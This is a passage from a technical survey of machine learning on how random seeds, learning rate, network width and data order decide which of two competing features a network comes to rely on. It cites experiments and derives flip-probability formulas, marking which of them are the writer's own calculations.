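Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks over a wide range of learning rates on data where a hard feature always gives the label and an easy one usually does. In their coloured digits, for example, colour matches the label on 97.5% of the training images. The easy feature carries no information about the label in the test images. The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy in each range of learning rates, with each accuracy averaged over at least three seeds.

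| Data (hard feature / easy feature) | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (shape / colour) | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits (shape / colour) | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits (shape / colour) | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Two digits (dim / bright) | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photograph with a digit (photograph / digit) | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
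| Photograph with a digit (photograph / digit) | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, until training became unstable. The deep convolutional networks gained far more than the fully connected ones. The effect was smaller in a transformer pretrained on other images, whose accuracy on the worst-performing group of CelebA faces rose from 40.9% to 48.2%.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the gains to how the network learns from images on which the features conflict. At any learning rate, the network learns the easy feature first. A large rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network soon becomes very confident, even on the conflicting images, which it gets wrong. The cross-entropy signal from correctly classified images then fades, while the signal from the conflicting ones remains. With two classes and 2.5% conflicting images, the conflicting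 images supply 2.5% of the total signal when the outputs are zero, 58% when they have size 4, and 99% when they have size 8. The resulting updates break up the parts of the network that rely on the easy feature. At a small rate these updates are weaker, and the network can keep the easy feature and memorize the exceptions.

In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting images during training. The correlation doesn't rule out other causes. An earlier explanation held that large learning rates make the average losses on agreeing and conflicting images more equal, but on both digit data sets these losses were closer to equal at the small learning rate.

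Other settings besides the learning rate also produce these gains. For ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, the best learning rate gave 92.2%, the best momentum (a running average of past steps) gave 91.2%, and the best batch size gave 90.3%. A loss function that emphasizes hard examples gave 91.8%.

In the theory of Li and colleagues, a large learning rate favours whatever a simple classifier can learn, which would be colour. In the experiments of Barsbey and colleagues, a large learning rate helped shape. Both results can hold if the feature a network learns first is not always the one it ends up relying on. The networks in the experiments also learned colour first, and they stopped relying on it only because colour and shape conflicted in some training images. If colour and shape agree on every training image, a larger learning rate could even strengthen the preference for colour. Neither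 study reports how often the winning feature changed from seed to seed, so the effect of the learning rate on the required advantage has to be inferred.

### How each setting affects the required advantage

| Setting | Likely effect on the required advantage | Basis, and where results conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller σ, two-layer paths | Lowers it slowly | Calculated from the flip formula. Additive gradient noise could cancel the gain. |
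| Smaller σ, three or more layers | None, as long as training is already rich | Calculated. Saxe and colleagues found a large effect of scale in such a network, but their sweep crossed from lazy to rich. |
| Very large σ with many neurons (lazy) | Lowers it, but the winner supplies little more than half of the output | Calculated for linear paths. A fixed kernel can favour the wrong feature on every seed. |
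| Larger weights in the later layer | Lowers it in linear networks if those weights are all the same size | Calculated. In ReLU networks, Kunin and colleagues found faster feature learning, so the linear result may not carry over. |
| Smaller learning rate, little gradient noise | Almost none | Calculated. |
| Larger learning rate, features always agree | Unknown, and may favour the simpler feature | Inferred from the theory of Li and colleagues. The two-path model predicts no effect. |
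| Larger learning rate, some conflicting images | Lowers it for the feature that is right on those images | Inferred from the accuracies of Barsbey and colleagues, which rose by up to 54 points in ResNet-50 but by 0.1 in one fully connected network. |

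## How network width changes the influence of the seed

Most of the calculations so far gave each feature a single neuron. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and at the start of training many of them respond slightly to colour, to shape or to both. The number of neurons in a layer is its *width*, written m here. A wider layer has more random starting weights, so each one matters less and the required advantage falls. It can fall quickly if all of a feature's neurons contribute to its early growth, but very slowly if only the one with the largest starting weight does.

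### Summing over neurons or following the largest

Suppose each feature has m neurons of growth order 2, the two-weight paths from before. Every path of a feature grows by the same factor, so the paths keep their starting proportions. Together they behave like one path whose starting size U is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes. Such a sum varies little between seeds when m is large. The ratio of the two features' starting sizes typically differs from 1 by about 1/√m, which is 3% for 1,000 neurons. With one neuron each, a factor of two or more was common. The faster feature still gains a factor of U^(−δ) during the growth phase, so a flip probability of 1% requires

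δ ≈ 2.33 / (√m · ln(1/U)).

With m = 1,000 and U = 0.01, the required advantage is 1.6%, compared with 90% for a single neuron with σ = 0.01. Like the earlier formulas, this one comes from the simple model and is not a published result.

With growth order 3, width reduces the seed's influence much less, because a neuron's relative growth is proportional to its size. Suppose two neurons serve the same feature and one starts twice as large as the other. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has only doubled. Which feature the network learns therefore depends on the largest neuron serving each feature, and adding more neurons only makes the size of that neuron more predictable.

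### The multi-view theorem

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, tried to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks works so well by analysing a network in which the largest neuron wins. They trained ten copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and changed only the random seeds. The copies scored 71.7% on average individually, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 76.9%. All the copies fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the gain suggests that they had learned different features.

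Their explanation is that many images contain several cues, called *views*, each of which is enough to identify the class. A network can recognize a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph taken from the front may not show the wheels. Suppose there are two classes with two views each, 80% of the images show both views of their class, and 20% show only one. The network quickly learns one view per class, which classifies 90% of the images correctly. Those images then contribute almost no gradient, as in gradient starvation. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the other view, so it memorizes them by their noise. It finishes with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy. With another seed, it can learn the other view instead and reach the same accuracies.

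The theorem extends this to k classes. Each class has two views, and each view is a direction at right angles to all the others. A fraction 1 − μ of the images contain both views of their class at full strength, and the rest contain one at full strength and the other more weakly. Every image also contains noise and faint traces of the other classes' views. Over an image's many patches, these traces add up to more than the signal, so a linear classifier fails.

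The network has m neurons for each class. Each neuron processes every patch, and the score of a class is the sum of its neurons' outputs. The activation function is a ReLU with a smoothed corner. Its output is proportional to z^q when the input z is small and positive, and is linear above a threshold. The main proof uses q = 4, but the result also holds for other q ≥ 3. The output weights are fixed, so q is also the growth order.

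Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, with probability approaching 1 as k grows, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss reaches perfect training accuracy and a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. For nearly every class, the network learns only one of the two views. The error is close to half of μ because, in images with a weak view, either view is equally likely to be the weak one, so the view the network learned is weak in half of them.

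Allen-Zhu and Li remark that even if one view consistently has a larger weight in the images than the other, the random starting weights can still reverse the order in which the network learns them. This is the same near-tie, in a network with many neurons. The theorem does not give the probability of a reversal for a particular advantage.

The theorem also concerns the limit of very many classes. In its main version, the weaker view in images from the share μ has a weight of about k^(−0.01), where k is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes that is 0.93, so the view is hardly missing. The appendix covers a wider range of settings, but a developer should rely on the theorem's mechanism rather than its numbers.

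One of their experiments tested whether extra width lets a single network learn all the views. They joined ten ResNet-34 networks into one large network and trained the sum of the outputs, so that all ten parts shared one error. The large network scored 68.9% on CIFAR-100, below the 71.7% of a single ResNet-34 and far below the 76.9% of ten trained separately and averaged. This fits the theory that once one part has learned a view, the shared error is too small to teach the other parts a different one. In lazy networks, joint training did better than averaging separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, ten copies of one such network scored 69.4% when trained jointly and 67.4% when trained separately and averaged.

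Training networks from different seeds to reproduce the averaged outputs of an ensemble, a method called knowledge distillation, can make them more alike. The averaged outputs carry information about both views, which encourages each new network to learn both. Ten ResNet-34 networks trained this way scored 73.6% on average, and averaging their outputs added only 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 points for the original ten. Distillation reduces the seed's influence by teaching each network every view the ensemble uses, including any the developer would prefer it to ignore.

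### Competition between kinds of input

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a parallel result for networks that combine two modalities, such as text and images. Each modality has its own one-layer encoder with m neurons per class, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. The activation function is again the smoothed ReLU. In the linear theory of competing sensors described earlier, the data determine which modality the network learns first, but in this network the starting weights matter too.

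Each modality r is *insufficient* in a small share μᵣ of examples, meaning its signal for the right class is weaker than its signals for wrong ones. A network trained on one modality alone reaches a test error of about μᵣ. When both are trained together, one modality wins each class, and the other's encoder stays close to its random starting weights for that class. The joint network's test error is therefore close to p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where pᵣ is the chance that modality r wins. Suppose text is insufficient in 2% of examples and images in 10%, and text wins 80% of the classes. The joint network's error is then about 3.6%, worse than the 2% or so for a network trained only on text.

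Huang and colleagues trained networks to classify items from text, pictures, or both, and the better single-modality network outperformed the joint one. They also froze each encoder after joint training and tested it alone. For some classes that an image-only network had handled reasonably well, the jointly trained image encoder's accuracy fell to zero. Because these results compare classes rather than seeds, they show that modalities compete but not how often a new seed changes which modality wins.

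The proof does contain an explicit condition for winning. Let Γᵣ be the largest overlap, among the m neurons for a class, between a neuron's starting weights and the direction of modality r's feature. Let sᵣ be the average of the feature's signal strength raised to the power q, over the examples of that class in which both modalities are sufficient. Up to a constant, sᵣ is the growth rate. Modality 1 wins the class if

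Γ₁ · s₁^(1/(q−2)) > Γ₂ · s₂^(1/(q−2)),

with a small margin that shrinks as the number of classes grows. This is the condition for the race between single neurons of order q, with the one starting weight replaced by the largest of m. Huang and colleagues also prove that the chance of winning never falls below m^(−C) for some constant C, even for a modality with a much weaker signal.

### A flip probability for m neurons

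We can turn the winning condition into a flip probability. The formula below is calculated here and does not appear in either paper. If the starting weights are Gaussian, the largest of m overlaps is about √(2·ln m) times the typical size, and its logarithm varies between seeds on a scale of about 1/(2·ln m). Extreme-value theory gives the shape of that variation, and the difference between the logarithms of two such maxima follows a logistic distribution. The slower feature wins if this difference exceeds ln(1 + δ)/(q − 2), so

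flip probability ≈ 1 / (1 + m^(2·ln(1+δ)/(q−2))).

The initialization scale σ cancels, as it did for single neurons of order 3 or more. For small δ the exponent is about 2δ/(q − 2). Huang and colleagues' lower bound for the weaker modality has the same exponent in that case, which is some evidence that the formula has the right form.

The formula is accurate only for very large m. At m = 1,000, it gives a largest draw of about 3.7 times the typical size, but the true average is 3.2 times. For q = 3, the table therefore also includes values computed by numerical integration over the actual distributions of the two largest draws.

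| Neurons per feature | Flip probability at δ = 0.1, formula | Same, numerical | Required advantage, formula | Same, numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 34% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 26% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The required ratio of growth rates falls from 64 for a single neuron to about 1.4 for 1,000, then declines slowly. At δ = 0.1, the formula gives a flip probability of 1% only at about 30 billion neurons. The formula also implies that a network with q = 4 needs the square of the width to match one with q = 3, so it would take a million neurons to match a thousand.

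A feature's growth rate in these networks depends steeply on its signal. With q = 4, a feature whose signal is 10% stronger grows 1.1⁴ = 1.46 times as fast. At a width of 1,000, it still loses to the weaker feature for about 10% of random seeds.

Each class has its own neurons and therefore its own race, so flips should be counted separately for each class. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and the stronger view has a 26% chance of losing each race. If the races are independent, almost every network will use the stronger view in 71% to 77% of its classes. A developer who checks only whether the stronger view wins in most classes will conclude that the seed has no effect. But in any particular class, a new seed has a 26% chance of making the network rely on the weaker view.

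### Networks that become deterministic as they widen

Another theory, the *mean-field* description, divides the network's output by its width m, so that each neuron contributes a share of order 1/m and none can dominate. It increases the learning rate to match. The internal features still change during training, even at infinite width. In that limit, each neuron behaves like an independent sample from one distribution, and the kernel is an average over that distribution. The averages are exact, so every weight seed gives the same predictions.

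Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how far networks of finite width deviate from this limit. They found that kernels and predictions vary between seeds by an amount proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons in each layer. The size of this variation depends on the sampling error from averaging over those neurons and on how an error in one layer or prediction spreads to other layers and predictions during training.

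A lazy network with one training example shows how this works. The kernel is a single number K that stays fixed, and the error on the example decays as y·e^(−Kt). If K has mean λ and variance κ/m between seeds, the variance of the error is about

(κ/m)·y²·t²·e^(−2λt).

The variance rises until t = 1/λ, then falls as every network fits the example. For this example, the seed affects only when the network learns the answer. On an input outside the training set, such as a blue square, networks with different seeds still give different outputs after training.

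Bordelon and Pehlevan checked the theory on 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256. Networks that learned features more strongly varied less on a test input than lazier ones did. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that rich training magnifies accidental differences in deeper paths. The two-weight path may explain their result, because once its contribution w is much larger than the starting imbalance between its weights, its kernel strength depends almost entirely on w, which the data determine. When colour and shape are redundant, however, the data determine only the sum of their contributions, so nothing corrects an accidental difference in how they divide it. A test with one training example cannot show this problem.

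The size of the data set also limits the theory. In a two-layer linear network of width m trained on P unrelated examples, the variance of the training error grows as P/m, and the calculation breaks down when P approaches m. Image networks are usually trained on far more examples than they have neurons per layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that the calculation is not a rigorous proof.

They therefore trained six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with eight seeds at each width. At equal training accuracy, wider networks consistently varied less between seeds. Narrow networks also learned more slowly, even after their outputs were averaged over the seeds, so width changed the average behaviour as well as the variation around it. If width affects the learning of colour and shape unequally, it may change δ, as depth does.

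If the seed's effect on a prediction does shrink as 1/√m, with a standard deviation between seeds of c/√m, the flip probability is Φ(−M·√m/c), where M is the average margin by which the favoured feature wins on a conflicting image. For small advantages, M is proportional to the advantage δ, so the required advantage falls as 1/√m, and making the network 100 times wider divides it by 10. When the largest neuron wins, however, widening the network from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons reduces the required advantage only from 0.39 to 0.22.

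### Which description fits networks in use

The two theories assume different amounts of growth. In a mean-field network, each neuron needs to supply only a small share of the output, so training can end before the neurons have grown much. In the earlier example, two neurons of order 3 start at sizes 2 and 1. When the larger one has grown by half, the ratio of their sizes has risen only from 2 to 2.5, and the sum over all neurons still matters. If the larger one has to grow a hundredfold, the ratio ends at about 100 and the rest of the layer no longer matters. Which case a real network resembles depends on its depth, its starting scale and how many neurons share a feature.

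Ordinary image networks probably lie between the two. Depth raises the growth order above 2, which favours the largest neuron, but a standard ReLU lacks the smoothed corner that the multi-view proof relies on. A two-layer ReLU network that trains both layers has growth order 2, and if its neurons cannot change direction, their contributions add up as in the sum calculated above.

Allen-Zhu and Li's results contain some indirect evidence about width. They trained a 28-layer ResNet at two widths, one with five times as many channels per layer as the other, and averaged ten copies of each.

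| Data | Network | Single network | Average of ten | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Narrow | 95.2% | 96.3% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Five times wider | 96.7% | 97.2% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Narrow | 76.4% | 81.1% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | Five times wider | 81.5% | 84.7% | 17% |

When networks differ only slightly, averaging should remove errors roughly in proportion to the variance between them. If that variance were proportional to 1/m, the benefit of averaging would have fallen by about four fifths, but it fell by only a third on CIFAR-10 and by less on CIFAR-100. So the differences between seeds shrank much more slowly than the mean-field law predicts. This is not a direct test of the theory, because the networks did not use mean-field scaling and their data seeds also differed.

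A more direct test would be to count flips at two widths. Suppose 26% of seeds flip at a width of 1,000. At a width of 10,000, the largest-neuron calculation predicts about 18% and the averaging calculation predicts about 2%. Training networks on two exactly tied features would also distinguish the calculations. If the largest neuron determines the outcome, each wide network will still rely almost entirely on one feature, with half of the networks relying on each. If the neurons' contributions average out, the networks will move towards the same even mixture of both features as they widen. Until someone runs such a test on the network in question, it is safer for a developer to assume that extra width will do little to reduce the seed's influence when the features are nearly tied.

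### Similar accuracy can hide different features

Networks of different widths can score almost the same on test images without having learned the same thing, because you can't tell from the accuracy which view each network learned. The multi-view theorem holds for any number of neurons per class from a power of log k up to k, and the test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ at all of these widths. The accuracy is consistent because the errors are spread over many classes and each view is missing equally often.

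Two such networks with equally strong views and μ = 10% are each wrong on about 5% of the test images. They share only half of their errors, so exactly one of them is right on about 5% of the images. If μ were zero, every image would show both views, and both networks could score perfectly while relying on different views in half of the classes.

Variation in accuracy between seeds can also understate how much the networks' features differ. On CIFAR-100, Allen-Zhu and Li found standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.4 points between seeds, yet averaging the outputs of ten networks raised accuracy by several points. On artificial Gaussian data, accuracies varied more, by 0.5 to 1.0 points, but averaging gained nothing, so variation in accuracy is a poor guide to differences in features. In the ResNet-34 experiment, heat maps showed that the ten networks used different parts of a car to recognize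 it, which could not be seen from their accuracies.

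## Separating the effect of starting weights from that of data order

When a network trained with a new seed relies on a different feature, the cause could be its starting weights, the order of its training images, or another source of chance, such as random image alterations or dropout. Training code often controls all of these with one seed. Rounding on parallel hardware, which no seed controls, could also be the cause, though its effect is small. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, by Summers and Dinneen, it changed the output of a single operation by about 0.003%.

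A developer needs to know which source of randomness is responsible, because a remedy for one may not help with another. Extra width, for example, averages out the starting weights but does not change which images come first. Readers can also easily misjudge what a seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, reports standard deviations over three seeds. According to its appendix, the seed set the starting weights and the dropout but not the shuffling, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order.

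### Crossing weight seeds with data seeds

To separate the two sources, a developer can choose I weight seeds and J data seeds and train a network on every combination. Everything else stays fixed, including the dropout seed, and the arithmetic is deterministic. Let F_ij be the share of blue squares and red circles that the network with weight seed i and data seed j sorts by shape. Then

F_ij = μ + W_i + D_j + R_ij.

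Here μ is the average over all runs, W_i is the effect of weight seed i averaged over data orders, and D_j is the effect of data seed j averaged over starting weights. The remainder R_ij is the *interaction*, the effect of one particular pairing. The variance of F between runs is V_W + V_D + V_R.

To estimate the parts, arrange the results in a table with one row per weight seed and one column per data seed. Let M_W be J times the variance of the row averages and M_D be I times the variance of the column averages. Let M_R be the sum of the squared remainders divided by (I − 1)(J − 1). Then

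V_R = M_R, V_W = (M_W − M_R)/J, V_D = (M_D − M_R)/I.

The subtraction removes the scatter that row and column averages have even when a seed has no effect of its own.

The weight seed and data seed can affect which feature a network learns entirely through their interaction. Suppose each seed is either 1 or 2, and the network learns shape when the two seeds match and colour when they differ. For every weight seed and every data seed, the network then learns shape in half of the runs, so the main-effect variances V_W and V_D are zero, even though changing either seed alone always switches the learned feature.

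An experiment that varies one source at a time mixes these parts. Varying only the weights gives V_W + V_R on average, and varying only the order gives V_D + V_R. Adding the two counts the interaction twice, so

V_R = (variance from weights) + (variance from order) − (variance from both).

This makes it possible to estimate the split from published standard deviations, even when a study does not report it.

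Recording only which feature wins each run exaggerates the interaction between the weight seed and the data seed. Suppose each seed adds an independent Gaussian term of the same typical size, and shape wins if the total is positive. The two effects are purely additive, but in a table of winners each seed explains a third of the variance and their interaction explains the other third. A graded measure, such as the ratio of the two features' contributions before either dominates, avoids this.

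The design also needs more seeds than one might expect from the number of runs. A 10 × 10 table contains 100 networks, but only ten independent draws if the starting weights determine the outcome. With ten weight seeds, the estimate of V_W is typically off by almost half, no matter how many data orders are used.

### When data order can decide

Data order can matter even if every run starts from identical weights, because a network may come to rely on one of two features before it has trained on enough examples to show which is better. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose colour predicts the label correctly on 90% of images and shape on 88%, with independent errors and equally strong signals. Each image adds +1 to a feature's growth if the feature is right and −1 if it is wrong. The average is 0.80 for colour and 0.76 for shape, a difference of 0.04.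 The variance of the difference is (1 − 0.80²) + (1 − 0.76²) = 0.78, so its standard deviation is 0.88 per image.

After n images, the average difference still has mean 0.04, but its standard deviation has fallen to 0.88/√n. Colour is ahead with 99% reliability once

n ≈ (2.33 × 0.88 / 0.04)² ≈ 2,650.

After one batch of 128 images, shape is ahead in 30% of data orders, and after 1,000 images it is ahead in 8%. If a network settles on a feature this early, the order of the data partly determines which one it learns.

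The number of images colour needs to take the lead depends on how the two features' errors overlap. If shape is wrong on every image where colour is wrong, plus another 2%, colour takes the lead when the first of those extra images appears, which happens within 228 images in 99% of data orders. If the features always agree and their signals never vary in size, data order has no effect in this way.

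The number of images a network sees before it settles on a feature depends on the training settings. In the two-weight path model, the growth phase lasts about ln(1/σ)/(ηs) steps, which is 58 steps with σ = 0.01, a learning rate η of 0.1 and s = 0.8. With batches of 128, the network sees about 7,400 images in that time, and the better feature almost always leads. With batches of 16, it sees only about 920, and the weaker feature leads on 8.5% of data orders when both paths start at the same size.

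Random starting weights are a second source of randomness, and their importance relative to data order depends on the network's width. With batches of 16, data order shifts the logarithm of the ratio between the two paths by about 0.17. If each feature has one path with Gaussian starting weights, those weights shift it by about 1.6, so data order contributes 1% of the variance. With 1,000 paths per feature, the starting weights shift it by about 0.03, and data order contributes about 97%. In this model, widening the network makes the weight seed nearly irrelevant but does not change the influence of the data seed.

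Shuffling a fixed data set also limits the effect of data order. The first full pass contains every image once, so the totals at its end are the same for every order, and only a commitment to a feature before that point can depend on the shuffle. The choice of images matters throughout training. A random training set of 1,000 images has about an 8% chance of making shape look better than colour, and a new seed would not correct that.

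### Experiments that vary one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing one source of chance at a time and training 100 networks for each source.

| Source varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Image alterations | 0.23 | 10.7% |
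| Rounding in the graphics library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the four sources had acted independently, the standard deviation for all of them together would have been about 0.47. It was 0.26, which means that most of the variance is interaction. This is because training amplifies any disturbance until the networks are about as different as two networks from unrelated seeds. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and by the third epoch one such network differed from the original by 10 points of accuracy. The same change to a linear model left all its test predictions the same, but one hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

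Summers and Dinneen measured accuracy, disagreement and similarity of internal activations, but not feature choice, so their results do not show that a one-bit change can switch the feature a network relies on. Two networks can disagree on a tenth of the test images while both use colour. In the path model, a one-bit change leaves the ratio of the starting weights almost unchanged, so it could switch the feature only if the two features were almost perfectly tied. Counting how often one-bit changes switch the feature would show whether feature choice is as unstable as individual predictions.

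Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared more sources of variance on five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and sentence classification. For each source they trained with 200 seeds while holding the other sources fixed, and they ran 200 more trainings with every seed fixed to measure numerical noise. Resampling the data set produced the most variance. The starting weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. They warn that the contributions cannot be summed to get the total, as one would expect if the sources interact.

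Other studies disagree about which seed matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) lists one that found starting weights more important than data order at a low learning rate, and another in which fixing the weights made the networks' predictions more alike while fixing the order had no effect. These results may be compatible with those of Summers and Dinneen, because a network trained gently stays closer to its starting weights and so keeps more of the weight seed's effect. Jordan reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depended on how long training lasted.

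### A fully crossed experiment

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used the crossed design when fine-tuning BERT, a language model, to classify sentences. They used 25 weight seeds and 25 data seeds on three small data sets and 15 of each on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in total. The weight seed set only the starting weights of the final layer, which are 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

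Dodge and colleagues report the typical standard deviation of validation performance among runs that share a weight seed, among runs that share a data seed, and among all runs. They do not report shares of the variance, but approximate shares can be calculated from these figures with the equations above.

| Task | Weight seed alone | Data seed alone | Interaction and other noise |
|---|---|---|---|
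| Recognizing paraphrases | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| Judging grammar | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| Classifying film reviews | 0% | 27% | 73% |

Rounding in the published figures can move these shares by several percentage points, and the last column may include the effect of dropout. Even so, neither seed alone explains much of the variance. On the three smaller data sets, some runs diverged and did little better than always giving the most common answer, so part of the variance there comes from whether training worked.

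The weight seed still seems to have an effect of its own. Dodge and colleagues found significant differences between the best and worst seeds, but they picked these extremes from 25 seeds before testing them, which exaggerates the significance. A more convincing result is that one weight seed came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. That seed gives the final layer the same starting weights on every task, while the data order differs between tasks.

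The entailment task, the second in the table, has about 2,500 training examples. By the sampling calculation, that is slightly too few to rank two features that are right 90% and 88% of the time with independent errors, so the examples themselves could favour the worse feature.

### What variation in accuracy reveals about features

Jordan trained 60,000 ResNets on CIFAR-10 for each of four training lengths and found that most of the variation in test accuracy after long training does not reflect differences in the networks' quality. Among the networks trained for 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the highest-scoring network beat the lowest-scoring by 1.4 points. But the quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test images beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. If each network had made its errors independently from image to image,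 the standard deviation would have been almost the same, at 0.145 points.

Correlations between errors on different test images give indirect evidence about features. Suppose half of the seeds learned to recognize cars by their wheels and half by their windows. Each network would then tend to get photographs without visible wheels right or wrong together, so errors on those photographs would be correlated across seeds. Jordan found only five pairs of test images whose errors departed from independence by more than two points. Either such all-or-nothing switching between features is rare on CIFAR-10, which would count against the multi-view explanation there, or nearly every test photograph shows enough of both features to hide it.

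Test images that resemble the training images can't distinguish these possibilities. Jordan found large, genuine differences between seeds when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Blue squares and red circles come from a different distribution, so accuracy on ordinary test images can vary very little between seeds even if the flip probability is 50%. Jordan's results also suggest that the spread Dodge and colleagues saw was partly genuine, since Jordan found real differences in quality between runs of the large version of BERT they used.

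### Language models since 2025

Researchers have varied the two seeds separately in a few language models, mostly to measure loss and benchmark scores. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. These figures imply that about 23% of the variance comes from the weights, 14% from the order and 63% from the interaction between them. With five runs per condition, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so these shares are rough. Averaging the outputs of several models gave most of its benefit when only one seed varied, and slightly more when that seed set the data order.

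*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of language prediction, was relatively stable, but according to the paper, perplexity alone does not reliably indicate what a model can do.

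*PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes and finds language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. It also includes 160-million-parameter models intended to separate the effects of starting weights and data order. The "weight-seed" models were supposed to share the original model's data order but not its starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared their earliest checkpoints and found that they shared the starting weights too. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained on a different data order. This resembles the one-bit result, but in a small language model.

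The mislabelling also affects studies that rely on these models. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used them to compare how much different kinds of text contribute at each stage of training, and found that data order may matter slightly more than starting weights. If its models were the mislabelled ones, it compared the effect of a new data order with that of a small numerical disturbance, so its result is not evidence about starting weights.

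### Experiments closer to feature choice

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognize properly nested strings of brackets. Every improperly nested string in training had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. Tests on strings with equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order showed which rule it used. The researchers trained each of 18 configurations of depth, attention heads and weight decay with every combination of five weight seeds and three data seeds.

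All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the strings that separated the rules, 24% of the networks counted perfectly and 10% followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Li and colleagues then kept the configuration fixed and compared the score's range across three data orders with its range across three weight seeds. The two ranges were similar. They were often above 10 points, and either could exceed 90, enough to turn a network that counts into one that checks nesting.

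The influence of data order is surprising, because both rules are right on every training string and the sampling calculation predicts no effect when signals have a constant size. Perhaps some strings make one rule easier to learn than the other, so the order determines which rule gets an early lead. Instability in training could also be the cause. Li and colleagues do not report the interaction between starting weights and data order, but they have published their models, so anyone could calculate it. The seed had no such influence where the configuration strongly favoured one rule. For example, no one-layer network learned the nesting rule on any seed.

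Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied differences between networks that arise during pretraining but show up only later. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the distances and angles between cities, varying only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, using cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on combinations of cities from different parts. Pretraining losses differed by at most 5%, but test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

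Crossing the starting weights and data orders of ten of these runs produced 90 new networks. Three of the original ten had scored at least 0.30. If starting weights alone decided the score, the 27 new networks that reused those three runs' weights would also have scored about that high, and the same would hold for data order. Only 2 of the 90 new networks scored that high. Networks that combined the best original run's starting weights with other data orders averaged 0.15, and those that combined its data order with other starting weights averaged 0.18. The highest-scoring new network reached 0.36, above both of the runs it came from (0.30 and 0.25).

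This points to a strong interaction, but each cell of the table contains only one run, so the table can't distinguish an interaction from uncontrolled numerical noise. Ten seeds are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of starting weights or data order alone. The test measures how well a network's internal map of the cities supports a new task, which is only partly like choosing between colour and shape.

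Yang and Park also separated the pretraining seed from the fine-tuning seed. For 43 randomly chosen pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in test scores. In a set of seven networks, changing the fine-tuning seed made a large difference only for those near the boundary between success and failure, as one would expect when competing features are nearly tied.

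A developer who finds a run in which the network learns the intended feature therefore can't count on reproducing that result by reusing the starting weights. Changing the data order, or adding examples that change the batches, may change the result. It is safer to keep the trained network and continue from it, provided that later training doesn't change which feature it uses.

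## Finding when in training the choice becomes fixed

Whether further training can switch a network from using shape to using colour depends on how far training has already gone. The *commitment time* is the point after which ordinary further training, meaning more steps on the same kind of data with the same settings, no longer changes which feature the network uses. A developer who knows this time can estimate how long a problem in the data will remain easy to fix.

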